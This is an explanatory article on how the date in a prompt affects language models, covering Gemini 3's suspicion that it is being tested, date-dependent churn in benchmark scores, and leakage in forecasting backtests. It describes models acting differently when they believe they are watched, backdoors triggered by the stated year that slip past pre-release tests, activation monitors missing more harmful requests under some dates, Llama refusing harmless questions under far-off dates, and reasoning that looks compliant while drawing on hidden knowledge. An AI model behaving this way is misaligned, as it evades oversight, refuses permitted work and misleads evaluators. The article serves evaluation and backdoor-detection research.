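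Karpathy showed the model several items, but they were not independent because they all came from him. Three independent headlines, each with a ratio of ten, would have a combined ratio of 1,000 and bring even the doubtful model to 98%. But someone determined to fool the model could fabricate ten articles almost as easily as one, so for a model that suspects a trick, all of Karpathy's items together may have a ratio only slightly above 1. The table shows the effect, using an invented ratio of 1.5 for the items together.

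| Starting belief in a later date | Bundle from a suspected trickster (ratio 1.5) | Headlines with a ratio of 10 | Three independent headlines (ratio 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 34% | 98% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

This would explain why the search tool convinced the model when the pasted articles had not. Karpathy was much less likely to have faked the whole web than to have faked an article, so results the model fetched itself had a far higher ratio, even when they reported the same events.

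The explanation fails if the model suspects that the entire environment is a simulation, as Gemini did in February. Whoever built the simulation would also control the search tool, so its results would be about as likely whether or not the date was real. The likelihood ratio would then fall back towards 1, and hardly any text could persuade the model that the date is real.

Gemini also claimed to see signs of forgery in genuine images, a mistake that its starting belief does not excuse. If a model judges a picture to be fake because it shows 2025, and then treats the supposed forgery as evidence against 2025, it counts its starting belief twice. It can then become more confident of the wrong year with every true item it reads.

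A model can even accept evidence that the user is in a later year without updating its own date. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes showing the earlier Gemini 2.5 a security camera picture. The model responded that the year was wrong. After seeing some good evidence, it concluded that it was in April 2024 and the user was sending it information from 2025.

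### Three explanations

A stale default year is the best-supported explanation. Gemini 2.5 also assumed it was 2024, so the problem is older than Gemini 3. Users in that forum thread saw the error in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, while the consumer app gave the right date. One reply attributes the difference to the app's tools for looking up the date. Google's reminder about 2026 also fits this explanation, as does the finding that models tend to choose verb tenses as if the present were near the end of their training data, whatever date the prompt states.

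Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related behavior in which Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs have never existed. A model whose training data end in January 2025 can treat a true report from late 2025 as the same kind of contradiction.

But a stale default explains only why Gemini started from 2024, not why it kept assuming it was 2024 when the system prompt gave the correct date, or why it so often concluded that it was in a test. Many other models with outdated knowledge repeat the year in their prompt. Karpathy's narrower guess about a stale system prompt may well be right for his session, but it cannot apply to Blair's, where the prompt had the right date.

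Blair suggested that Google had trained the model so heavily on evaluations of various kinds that it expected almost anything to be one, and that Google DeepMind left the habit in place because it raised test scores. Part of this is well supported. The model card confirms that training included AI-generated data and reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving, and the safety report shows that the model suspected it was being tested during training. That suspicion was justified, since nearly every training prompt is an exercise of some kind.

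The rest of this explanation is conjecture. Google has not published how much of the training consisted of artificial tasks, and other companies train their models in similar ways. Researchers at Google could test the idea by giving the same dated prompts to versions of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning, and checking whether the doubts about the date grow. If Blair is right, the training affects the likelihood ratio as well as the starting belief, because a model that has worked through thousands of scenarios with invented news would expect a test to contain headlines about unfamiliar events.

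Someone discussing the February extracts proposed that the doubts were a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation. In an attack called prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in a web page or document, hoping that a model will obey them. A model trained to resist this might learn to distrust surprising text in general. Google DeepMind trains against such attacks, according to its safety report, which does not connect this training to dates. The proposal would explain distrust of pasted articles and search results, since attackers use both. It is a poor explanation for distrust of the system prompt, because a defence against injection should teach a model to trust the developer's instructions over anything it reads later. There is no direct evidence for the proposal, and it does not easily explain Blair's case.

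### What constant suspicion would mean

Some people see a benefit in this. One reader of the February extracts joked that humanity need only keep the world strange enough for AI to go on assuming that it is being tested and to behave accordingly. The serious argument is that a model that treats every conversation as a possible test, and behaves well when it does, should continue to behave well after release. A backdoor triggered by the model's own estimate of the date, rather than by a string in the prompt, might also stay inactive, because the model would never treat the trigger date as having arrived.

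The argument holds only if the suspicion is constant, but Gemini's varied. Blair's figures ranged from 10% to over 99%, and Karpathy's model went from complete disbelief to complete acceptance within one conversation. The suspicion must also improve behaviour. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini acted unethically less often when it thought it saw a trap or safety test, but more often when it thought it was in a puzzle or simulation. In the reasoning that users published, Gemini often described the present as fiction, a simulation or a hypothetical, which is closer to believing it is in a puzzle or simulation.

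On the other view, which Mowshowitz shares, the suspicion is simply bad. He thinks it plausibly causes some of Gemini 3's hallucinations and misbehaviour in ordinary use. A user's report on Google's forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes one example. While moving a website to a new format in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the model offered to add references about a war, but every link led to a missing page. Its explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. A model could invent a source for an event it treats as imaginary, but models also invent links when the date is not in doubt.

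Evaluators also can't assume that a model's behavior shows what it would do if it believed its actions had real consequences. A model that behaves badly in a test may have been playing along with what it took for fiction, and one that behaves well for a real user may have thought it was being watched.

Search makes the comparison even harder, because evaluators often run tests without internet access, while many users have search switched on. Karpathy's session suggests that the same weights can produce opposite conclusions about the date depending on whether search is on. Evaluators could run each test both with and without search and check the model's reasoning for any mention of the date, since Blair's edits show that doubt about the date may not appear in the answer.

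## How the date in the system prompt changes ordinary models

Gemini 3's reasoning included explicit objections to the date. Other models usually answer without commenting on the date line, but changing it still changes some of their answers, even to questions unrelated to time. This happens in models with no known backdoor, so a tester looking for a date trigger has to distinguish its effects from ordinary variation.

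In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays. Rob Lynch, a developer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. He reported average response lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%, in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. In a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, the probability of such a large gap arising by chance was below one in four million.

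Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce Lynch's result. Science Times (2023) quotes an update in which he reports failing again with 240 responses and points out that the lengths don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo also ran a test suited to such data and found no difference. Jeffrey, in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, states that others did reproduce the result, but doesn't name them.

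The objection to the t-test is fairly weak, because averages of 477 responses follow a bell curve closely even when the individual lengths do not. The failed repeat matters more, because if the effect were as large as Lynch's figures imply, a repeat with 240 responses for each month should have detected it about 95% of the time. Lynch also compared only one May prompt with one December prompt, so even a real difference could have come from any small change in the text rather than from the month. Separating these explanations requires testing many dates, not collecting more responses to the same two prompts.

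### Every day of one year

For *Dating the Model*, researchers at Mainz and the Universidad Iberoamericana ran nine models, with between 4 and 120 billion weights, under every date in 2024. For multiple-choice questions, the system prompt contained only the current date, and the researchers took the option letter the model rated most probable as its answer. For other tasks, the model wrote out its answer. Repeated runs under the same date gave identical results, so any difference in results between dates was due to the date. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, checked all the questions and classed none as depending on when they were asked.

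The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points.

| Test | Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions, multiple choice | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MMLU | Questions from many subjects, multiple choice | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 4.8 | 7.3 |
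| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 7.8 | 14.4 |

The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, had the widest gap on four of the five tests, so size gave no protection. The gaps were large enough to change the models' ranking. When the system prompt gave the date as 26 June 2024, Qwen3-Next led GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU and Llama 3.1 70B came fifth. With the date changed to 27 June, GPT-OSS-120B led and Llama came third.

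The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates is larger than the effect a tester would normally find. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates works out to about half a point, so two dates picked at random would usually give scores within a point of each other.

The arithmetic result may also depend on a small test. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are, within rounding, whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests the daily runs used about a tenth of the 1,319 questions the paper lists. If so, a 14-point gap is about 19 questions, and the same models would probably show a narrower gap on the full set.

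No date raised accuracy across models in general. For 27 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice test, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no trend over the year. Two models' scores were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The same model's scores on two different tests did so equally often.

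That rules out a shared pattern, but a single model could still show a trend. The 27 correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, and a correlation of 0.53 over 366 dates is unlikely to be chance. So at least one model seems to have improved or declined on one test as the stated date got later in the year.

### Why a date can change an unrelated answer

The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. When two options are almost equally likely, a slight shift from any earlier text can change which one the model picks. This also explains the small gaps on ARC-Challenge, where the models were right more often and had fewer near-ties.

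Confidence is an imperfect warning, though. Gemma 3 4B gave an average probability of 89% even to the answers that changed.

Longer answers give the date more chances to have an effect. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, but each word in a worked solution to an arithmetic problem depends on the words before it, so if the date changes an early word, the rest of the solution can change too. The researchers had expected step-by-step reasoning to make Llama 3.1 8B steadier on MMLU, but it made the model's accuracy vary more. Adding five worked examples to the prompt barely helped, reducing the average multiple-choice gap from 2.5 points to 2.3.

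Nothing suggests that models are especially sensitive to dates. For the same Llama model on MMLU, the researchers measured how much accuracy varied by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. Changing the date gave 0.78%, as did using six different wordings of the system prompt. Shuffling the answer options gave 0.75%, and changing the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) gave 0.61%. In a preliminary test, changing the user's stated location had about as much effect as changing the date. The date is unusual because it changes every day without anyone editing the prompt.

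The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the three multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's servers add the date automatically, so the researchers left the system prompt empty and ran each test twice a day from 3 to 9 December 2025. The two runs on each day gave identical scores, but GPQA scores varied by up to 4 points (about eight questions) over the week.

The GPT-5.1 test is weaker evidence than the sweep of 2024, because a company can change other things on its servers from one day to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gives a possible example from a chat interface, where researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 for its knowledge cutoff every day for about a month. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026, and on those days its comments were 16% longer and its scores differed. The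 researchers suspect that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A swap of models is less likely in the GPT-5.1 test, which used a named, fixed version through the API, but OpenAI could still have changed its hardware or serving software during the week.

### Answers that switch while the score stays still

A model's score can hide most of the changes in its answers. Zahran and colleagues therefore measured churn, the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when only the date changes. Let cᵢ(d) be 1 if the model gets item i right under date d and 0 if it gets it wrong. For N items and two dates,

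churn = (1/N) · Σ |cᵢ(d₁) − cᵢ(d₂)|

change in accuracy = |(1/N) · Σ (cᵢ(d₁) − cᵢ(d₂))|

Churn takes the absolute value of each item's change before averaging, while the change in accuracy averages first, so gains and losses cancel. Suppose that on a 96-item test, four answers go from right to wrong and two go from wrong to right. Churn counts all six, which is 6.3% of the items, but accuracy falls by only 2.1 points, a net loss of two items.

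Zahran and colleagues ran six models with 3 to 24 billion weights on 96 items from each of four tests. The tests were GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU questions from four subjects, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. They used nine dates from 2024 to 2026, a period they call plausible because people could have run these models then. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the median churn between two dates was 6.6%, while accuracy changed by a median of 2.3 points. The combination with the most churn averaged 23.7%.

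They then moved the date by one day. Separately, they changed the batch size while keeping the date fixed. The table shows each model's average churn over the four tests.

| Model | Different batch size | Next day | Two dates in 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.4% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
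| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Changing the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers, almost the same as the 4.2% for changing the batch size. In four of the six models, a one-day change switched about as many answers as a change of months or years. Only the two Llama models switched clearly fewer answers when the date moved by one day. For most of these models, then, the size of the date change hardly matters, and almost any small disturbance changes answers on the same sort of uncertain item.

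Llama 3.2 3B, for example, was asked to find the values of x for which x² + 1 equals zero in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. When the system prompt gave the date as 12 February 2025, it correctly answered x = 1. When the date was 10 February, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2 but did not reduce 2 to 0, and answered that no such value exists. The question is unrelated to dates, and the mistake is an ordinary slip.

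Changing the date altered the wording of answers far more often than the result. Depending on the model, 38% to 81% of answers differed between two dates. A researcher who quotes answers or compares them line by line will therefore see a much larger effect than one who reads only the score.

People who evaluate language models rarely control the date in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards, and none sets a fixed date by default or records the date with the results. They also read 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None reports the date, although 13 name the type of graphics processor. In the saved prompts they inspected from one leaderboard, Llama 3.2 3B received its template's fallback date, 26 July 2024, in a run on 27 September.

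### Refusals at far-off dates

Zahran and colleagues also extended their search for the most disruptive dates from 2024–2026 to any year up to 9999. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points on MMLU under 25 February 1941 and 20.8 on IFEval under 28 September 1963. Llama 3.1 8B lost 28.1 points on GSM8K under a date in 1342 and 36.5 on MMLU under 17 January 3846.

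The models mostly failed by refusing to answer. Zahran and colleagues read all 41 of Llama 3.2 3B's answers on MMLU and IFEval that were right under the normal date and wrong under dates in 1963. Twenty-five were refusals and ten were ordinary wrong answers. In the other six, the model did the task but first disputed the date, which broke an instruction. For example, when told to write without commas, it used commas in an opening objection that 1 July 1963 was before the birth of the computer.

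Most of the 25 refusals were generic, and only six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. The model still had the knowledge. When the researchers read its preferred answer letter directly instead of letting it write a response, the drop in its MMLU score under the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2.

The Llama templates state a cutoff of December 2023 on the line above the date. A date in 1963 contradicts that line, so Llama's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify refusing an algebra question. To test how much this line mattered, Zahran and colleagues changed it for Llama 3.2 3B and measured the loss again.

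| Cutoff stated in the prompt | Loss on MMLU, 1941 date | Loss on IFEval, 1963 date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (the default) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| No cutoff line | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Setting the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss. But a cutoff of 3000 also reduces the loss while keeping the contradiction, so the order of the two dates can't fully explain the loss. The other four models also receive a cutoff line, but they did not refuse test questions in this way.

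The exact day also matters. On MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B lost 19.8 points under 1 July 1963 but only 5.2 under 14 July 1963. Llama 3.1 8B, which did badly under 17 January 3846, lost nothing under 14 July 3846. When Zahran and colleagues tested 14 July in about 50 years between 1 and 9999, this model never lost more than 5.2 points on GSM8K or MMLU. Testing only one day per year could therefore miss a large drop on another day.

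None of the plausible dates, which ran from 2024 to 2026, lowered any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount relative to its baseline, although with 96 items the study could easily have missed a loss of a few points. GPT-OSS-20B's score on IFEval still differed by 24 points between the best and worst of about 15 plausible dates. Part of the reason is that, under some dates, the model more often got stuck in a loop and never gave a final answer.

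### Safety results under different dates

Some safety results also depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues took a stored set of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) that had all worked on Llama 3.2 3B under one date in 2026. Under other plausible dates, 68% to 85% of them still worked.

The experiment tested only prompts that had succeeded under the original date, so changing the date could only remove successes. It did not count prompts that failed under the original date but might succeed under another. The results are therefore not evidence that the other dates make the model safer. Similarly, a developer who records that an attack fails has shown this only for the date tested.

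The refusal rate for harmless questions varied less. No plausible date had a detectable effect on it in any of the six models, but some far-off dates did. Under two of those dates, Llama 3.2 3B refused 18% to 22% of harmless questions, compared with 6% normally.

The researchers also tested monitors that read the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to flag harmful requests. The monitors missed 1.5 to 2 times as many harmful requests under the plausible dates that most affected the model's output as under the date used to train them, although they still missed fewer than 5%. A probe's average score can therefore move with the date even in a model that has no backdoor, so a developer who watches for a jump on 1 January to catch a year trigger would need to know how far the average normally moves.

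### Finding a trigger among ordinary changes

Neither study looked for a backdoor, so their implications for finding one are inferred. Suppose a tester runs 96 tasks under a 2026 date and again under a 2027 date. With churn of 6.6%, about six results will change even in a model that has no backdoor. A backdoor that spoils 2% of the 2027 answers would add about two more changes, and the tester could not tell which changes it caused.

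Direction gives the tester some help. Ordinary switches go both ways and largely cancel out, while a backdoor that produces bad answers should only lower the score. If each ordinary switch is equally likely to go either way and independent of the others, then for N tasks, churn c and a backdoor that spoils a share r of the answers,

expected loss from the backdoor = rN

standard deviation of the ordinary net change = √(cN)

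The loss is twice the standard deviation when

N = 4c / r²

For a backdoor that spoils 2% of answers, this gives 4 × 0.066 / 0.0004 = 660 tasks. The tester can also keep the 96 tasks and use several dates in each year. If the ordinary changes on different dates are independent, using seven dates in each year works about as well as using 660 tasks with one date in each year.

| Share of answers spoiled | Expected loss in 96 tasks | Tasks needed with one date per year | Dates needed per year with 96 tasks |
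|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 106 | 2 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 660 | 7 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 2,640 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 264,000 | 2,750 |

These figures are minimums. A loss of exactly two standard deviations passes a threshold set at that level only about half the time, and a model with churn like SmolLM3's needs more than twice as many tasks. Detecting a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers would take more dates than there are days in a year, so comparing scores won't work.

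Testing many dates also helps distinguish a backdoor from ordinary variation. A backdoor tied to the stated year should produce a lasting step, with normal scores on every date up to 31 December and lower ones from 1 January onwards, while ordinary variation mostly looks like scatter. A tester could look for the step by plotting the scores in date order, but couldn't identify it from a single pair of dates.

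However, models without a backdoor can also change at New Year, so an abrupt change then would not prove that someone had trained a trigger into the model. *Dating the Model* tested only dates within 2024, but Zahran and colleagues measured how far each date from 2024 to 2026 shifted the models' output probabilities. The year accounted for most of the variation in Mistral Small and GPT-OSS-20B. The month mattered most for the Llama models, and January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities about five times as much as its median date did. These shifts did not cause significant losses of accuracy.

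A tester can guard against both effects with fairly little effort. Comparing 14 July 2026 with 14 July 2027 isolates the year, since comparing 31 December with 1 January would also change the day and month. Running the same dates on a related model believed to be clean shows how much a change of year normally affects behaviour. Testing several years also helps, because if a backdoor starts in 2027, the change in behaviour from 2025 to 2026 should look normal.

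If the tester knows what bad behaviour to look for, counting it directly works much better than watching a general score. The models trained to write exploitable code in one stated year did so often enough to show up in a direct comparison. If a model almost never writes such code when the stated year is 2026 but does so ten times when it is 2027, the difference is clear no matter how many arithmetic answers also changed. Churn is mainly a problem when the behaviour is rare or the tester doesn't know what it is.

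All of this assumes that the date line triggers the backdoor. A backdoor triggered by the model's own estimate of the date might produce no step, because changing the date line may not change that estimate.

### Fixing the date

*Dating the Model* recommends removing the date from the chat template where possible, and otherwise fixing it and reporting it with the results. Removing it does not appear to reduce accuracy. Without a date, every model's multiple-choice scores fell within the range of its scores across dates in 2024.

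Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, logging it with every result and reporting it alongside settings such as the random seed. When they held the date and everything else constant, their repeat runs reproduced every answer exactly. They also want developers to log the date during training. Changing only the date in the prompt of otherwise identical training examples noticeably changed the direction of Llama 3.2 3B's first weight update, although the researchers found no resulting difference in behaviour.

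A tester who uses a model through an API may be unable to control the date in the prompt, because the provider can add its own. She can still record the day of each run and ask the model what date it has been given. She can also ask for its cutoff, which might reveal a change of model, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5.

Fixing the date in the system prompt makes a test repeatable, but the test will then miss a backdoor that only other dates trigger. If a developer runs every pre-release test with the date set to 14 July 2026, a model that misbehaves only when the prompt is dated 2027 will pass them all. Removing the date has a similar drawback, because the model then relies on its own estimate of the current date, which is probably earlier than its release.

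Testers can fix the date within each run and change it between runs. Testing GPT-5 with one date for each month from its release to its scheduled shutdown would have taken 17 runs. Those runs would cover a trigger that responds to the stated month or year, but not one that also checks the date against file timestamps or recent news.

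## Asking a model to act as if it were an earlier date

A model given an earlier date in its system prompt still knows what it learned about later events, such as elections and wars, and this knowledge can affect its answers. The best measurements of this effect come from researchers who test language models as forecasters, because their tests often require a model to act as if it were an earlier date.

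The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the answers, but this can take months or years. In backtesting, the researcher avoids the wait by telling the model that today is some past date and asking it to predict what has happened since. For example, a researcher in 2026 might tell a model that today is 1 January 2023 and ask whether a new country will join NATO that year. The researcher knows that Finland did, so she can score the answer immediately.

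A good forecasting score means little if the model already knew the outcome. Researchers can avoid this by asking only about events after the model's training data end, a condition *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls true ignorance. But there are fewer such events for newer models, and comparing several models requires events later than all their cutoffs. The alternative is simulated ignorance, in which researchers instruct a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date.

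### Forecasts that draw on later knowledge

Li and colleagues tested whether simulated ignorance gives the same results as true ignorance. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions came before the earliest of the models' reported cutoffs, so every model could have learned them. The outcomes of the other 276 came after the latest cutoff. In the prompt, they told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes.

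The researchers used the Brier score, which for one forecast is

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. They then calculated

gap = average score on the later questions − average score on the earlier questions

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. If the instruction worked and the two sets of questions were equally hard, this gap would shrink to nearly zero. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. Averaged over the nine models, the remaining gap is about 0.07, the difference between scores of 0.17 and 0.24.

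The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events, such as elections, so thoroughly that an instruction cannot easily suppress that knowledge.

The later questions could have been harder, so the researchers checked how people had done on both sets. Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which probably comes from runs without the instruction, since the gap it reports with the instruction is about 0.07. Even that smaller gap is more than six times the human difference.

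The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which fall after GPT-5.1's reported cutoff but before the cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about. This suggests that DeepSeek's knowledge of the period leaked into its answers, but its cutoff is uncertain. The paper gives it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and Qian and colleagues found that the model's financial knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the period the questions cover.

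### Reasoning that looks compliant

Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before answering, hoping this would keep them to the stated date. They then used GPT-4o to check the reasoning for facts from after that date. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36. The table shows the results with the cutoff instruction.

| Models | Gap when answering directly | Gap when reasoning in writing | Reasoning free of later facts |
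|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained to reason at length | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
| Six others | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

Nearly all the reasoning looked compliant, yet the forecasts were better than those the models made when they truly lacked the knowledge. Written reasoning narrowed the gap only without the cutoff instruction. With the instruction, the gap grew slightly in both groups, although the paper's summary states that reasoning narrows it.

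The reasoning models had the larger gap. Li and colleagues think that training rewards these models both for correct answers and for reasoning that follows instructions, so they learn to write acceptable reasoning that leads to an answer they remember. The researchers did not test this explanation, and three models are too few to rule out others, such as the possibility that the reasoning models remember more.

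Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it used knowledge of later events. When asked to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and settled on 4%, which turned out to be a good forecast. A forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing. The leak becomes visible only when a researcher compares many such forecasts with forecasts about events the model's training data does not cover.

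Some answers obviously used information from after the date the model was told to assume. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the application. Checking the model's reasoning catches this kind of answer but misses the ceasefire forecast.

### Where a prompted cutoff works

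A forecast mixes knowledge with judgement, so it is hard to see what the model has suppressed. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used questions with a definite answer for each date. They told the model in the prompt that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year, and instructed it to assume it had never learned anything later and to reply with only the answer. They tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model on three sets of questions.

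| What the model must set aside | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that later changed (675 questions) | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word (303) | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that the question does not mention (689) | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

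In 2018, the right answer to the last question was 2020, because nobody knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. The models failed to switch to the answer that fitted the cutoff on about four in five questions of this kind. The likely reason is that the first two kinds of question name the thing that changed, so the model can recall when it changed and give the older answer. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so nothing prompts the model to leave it out.

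The 70% success rate for word meanings is less impressive than it looks, because a random change in wording would count as a success about half the time. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's definition was closer to the old meaning, relative to the new one, than its normal definition was.

Two reasoning models did far better on the third kind of question. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the wording of the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on between 12% and 20%. The forecasting study measured something different, which may explain why reasoning models had the larger gap there. To answer "2020", a model can work out that the pandemic came after 2018 and ignore it, which takes both good reasoning and knowledge of the pandemic. A forecast has no such fixed alternative answer, so a model that remembers there was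 no ceasefire has to guess what probability it would have given without that memory.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the results by having the model write one short sentence before answering, either restating its cutoff or recalling relevant facts with their dates. Doing both in that order raised GPT-4o's success on the third kind of question from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it instead to "think step by step" lowered success to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning brings up the events that the model should ignore. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 19.2%, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer normally and used a stricter definition of success.

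The researchers also built a test from 900 historical events. Each prompt set a cutoff zero to nine years before an event, such as a named battle, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. With a plain cutoff prompt, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "no" 72% of the time, and the two added sentences raised this to 89.5%. The remaining errors were on events whose dates the model knew.

### Later information that arrives through search

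Forecasting systems usually let the model search the web, because good forecasts need recent news. In a backtest, the researcher limits the search to pages dated before the day in the prompt. Paleka and colleagues explain that later information still gets through because publishers edit pages without changing the date on them, old articles appear beside new comments and links, and search engines often can't determine when a page was first published.

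The order of search results can also leak later information. A search limited to old pages still uses today's ranking, which reflects what became important afterwards. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date and contained later information. The second was an article about how the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president, works. Its rank alone was a leak, because hardly anyone searching for "jan 6" before 2020 would have wanted it. It presumably ranked so high because rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while Congress was certifying the Electoral College's votes. A model told that it was 2019 could infer from this result that 6 January would matter in American politics.

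A filter that removes pages with later facts would keep that article. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simpler search method that has learned nothing from later events, but accept that it may return much worse results. They can only infer that later events caused the ranking, since they cannot see how the search engine works.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often pages found through date-filtered searches contain information from after the cutoff. For each of 393 Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 pages, limiting the search to dates before the question opened. GPT-OSS-120B then rated each page for leaks of later information. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had one that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

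One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database first published in 2017 but since updated with launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. A page can also suggest that an event didn't happen by not mentioning it. On the question of whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

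El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page gave away the answer. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.244 without search, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most (lower is better). Nearly all of the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leaks. The effect across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose only questions with a leak. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

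### How much the safeguards recover

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses four safeguards against leaks from search and other tools:

- The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
- A second model reads each result and removes any that contains later information.
- Tools for data such as share prices stop at the forecast date, and Wikipedia pages come from old snapshots.
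- The system blocks web addresses that could show the outcome, such as the question's own page on a betting site.

Murphy had a third model recheck 2,272 search results. It classed 341 as leaks, of which the filter had already removed 320 (94%). The remaining 21 made up 1.5% of the results that the forecasting model saw. However, 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18%) had at least one of these leaks in their results.

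The filter also removed 577 results that the third model labeled clean, 30% of all such results. One was a page about typical June weather in Dijon, which the filter misclassified as a report on June 2025. The third model made mistakes too, so all these rates are approximate. Murphy did not measure how much the remaining leaks improved the forecasts. The safeguards also don't address what a model learned in training. To keep models from already knowing the outcomes, the study used only those with reported cutoffs before the forecast dates.

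In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) try to control both memory and search. Their system has a model search for older pages and write a draft forecast with reasons. It then splits the reasons into individual claims and checks when each became public knowledge. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which is checked the same way. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

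They measure leakage by how much the forecast depends on claims that are too recent:

leakage = Σ |φᵢ| · ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

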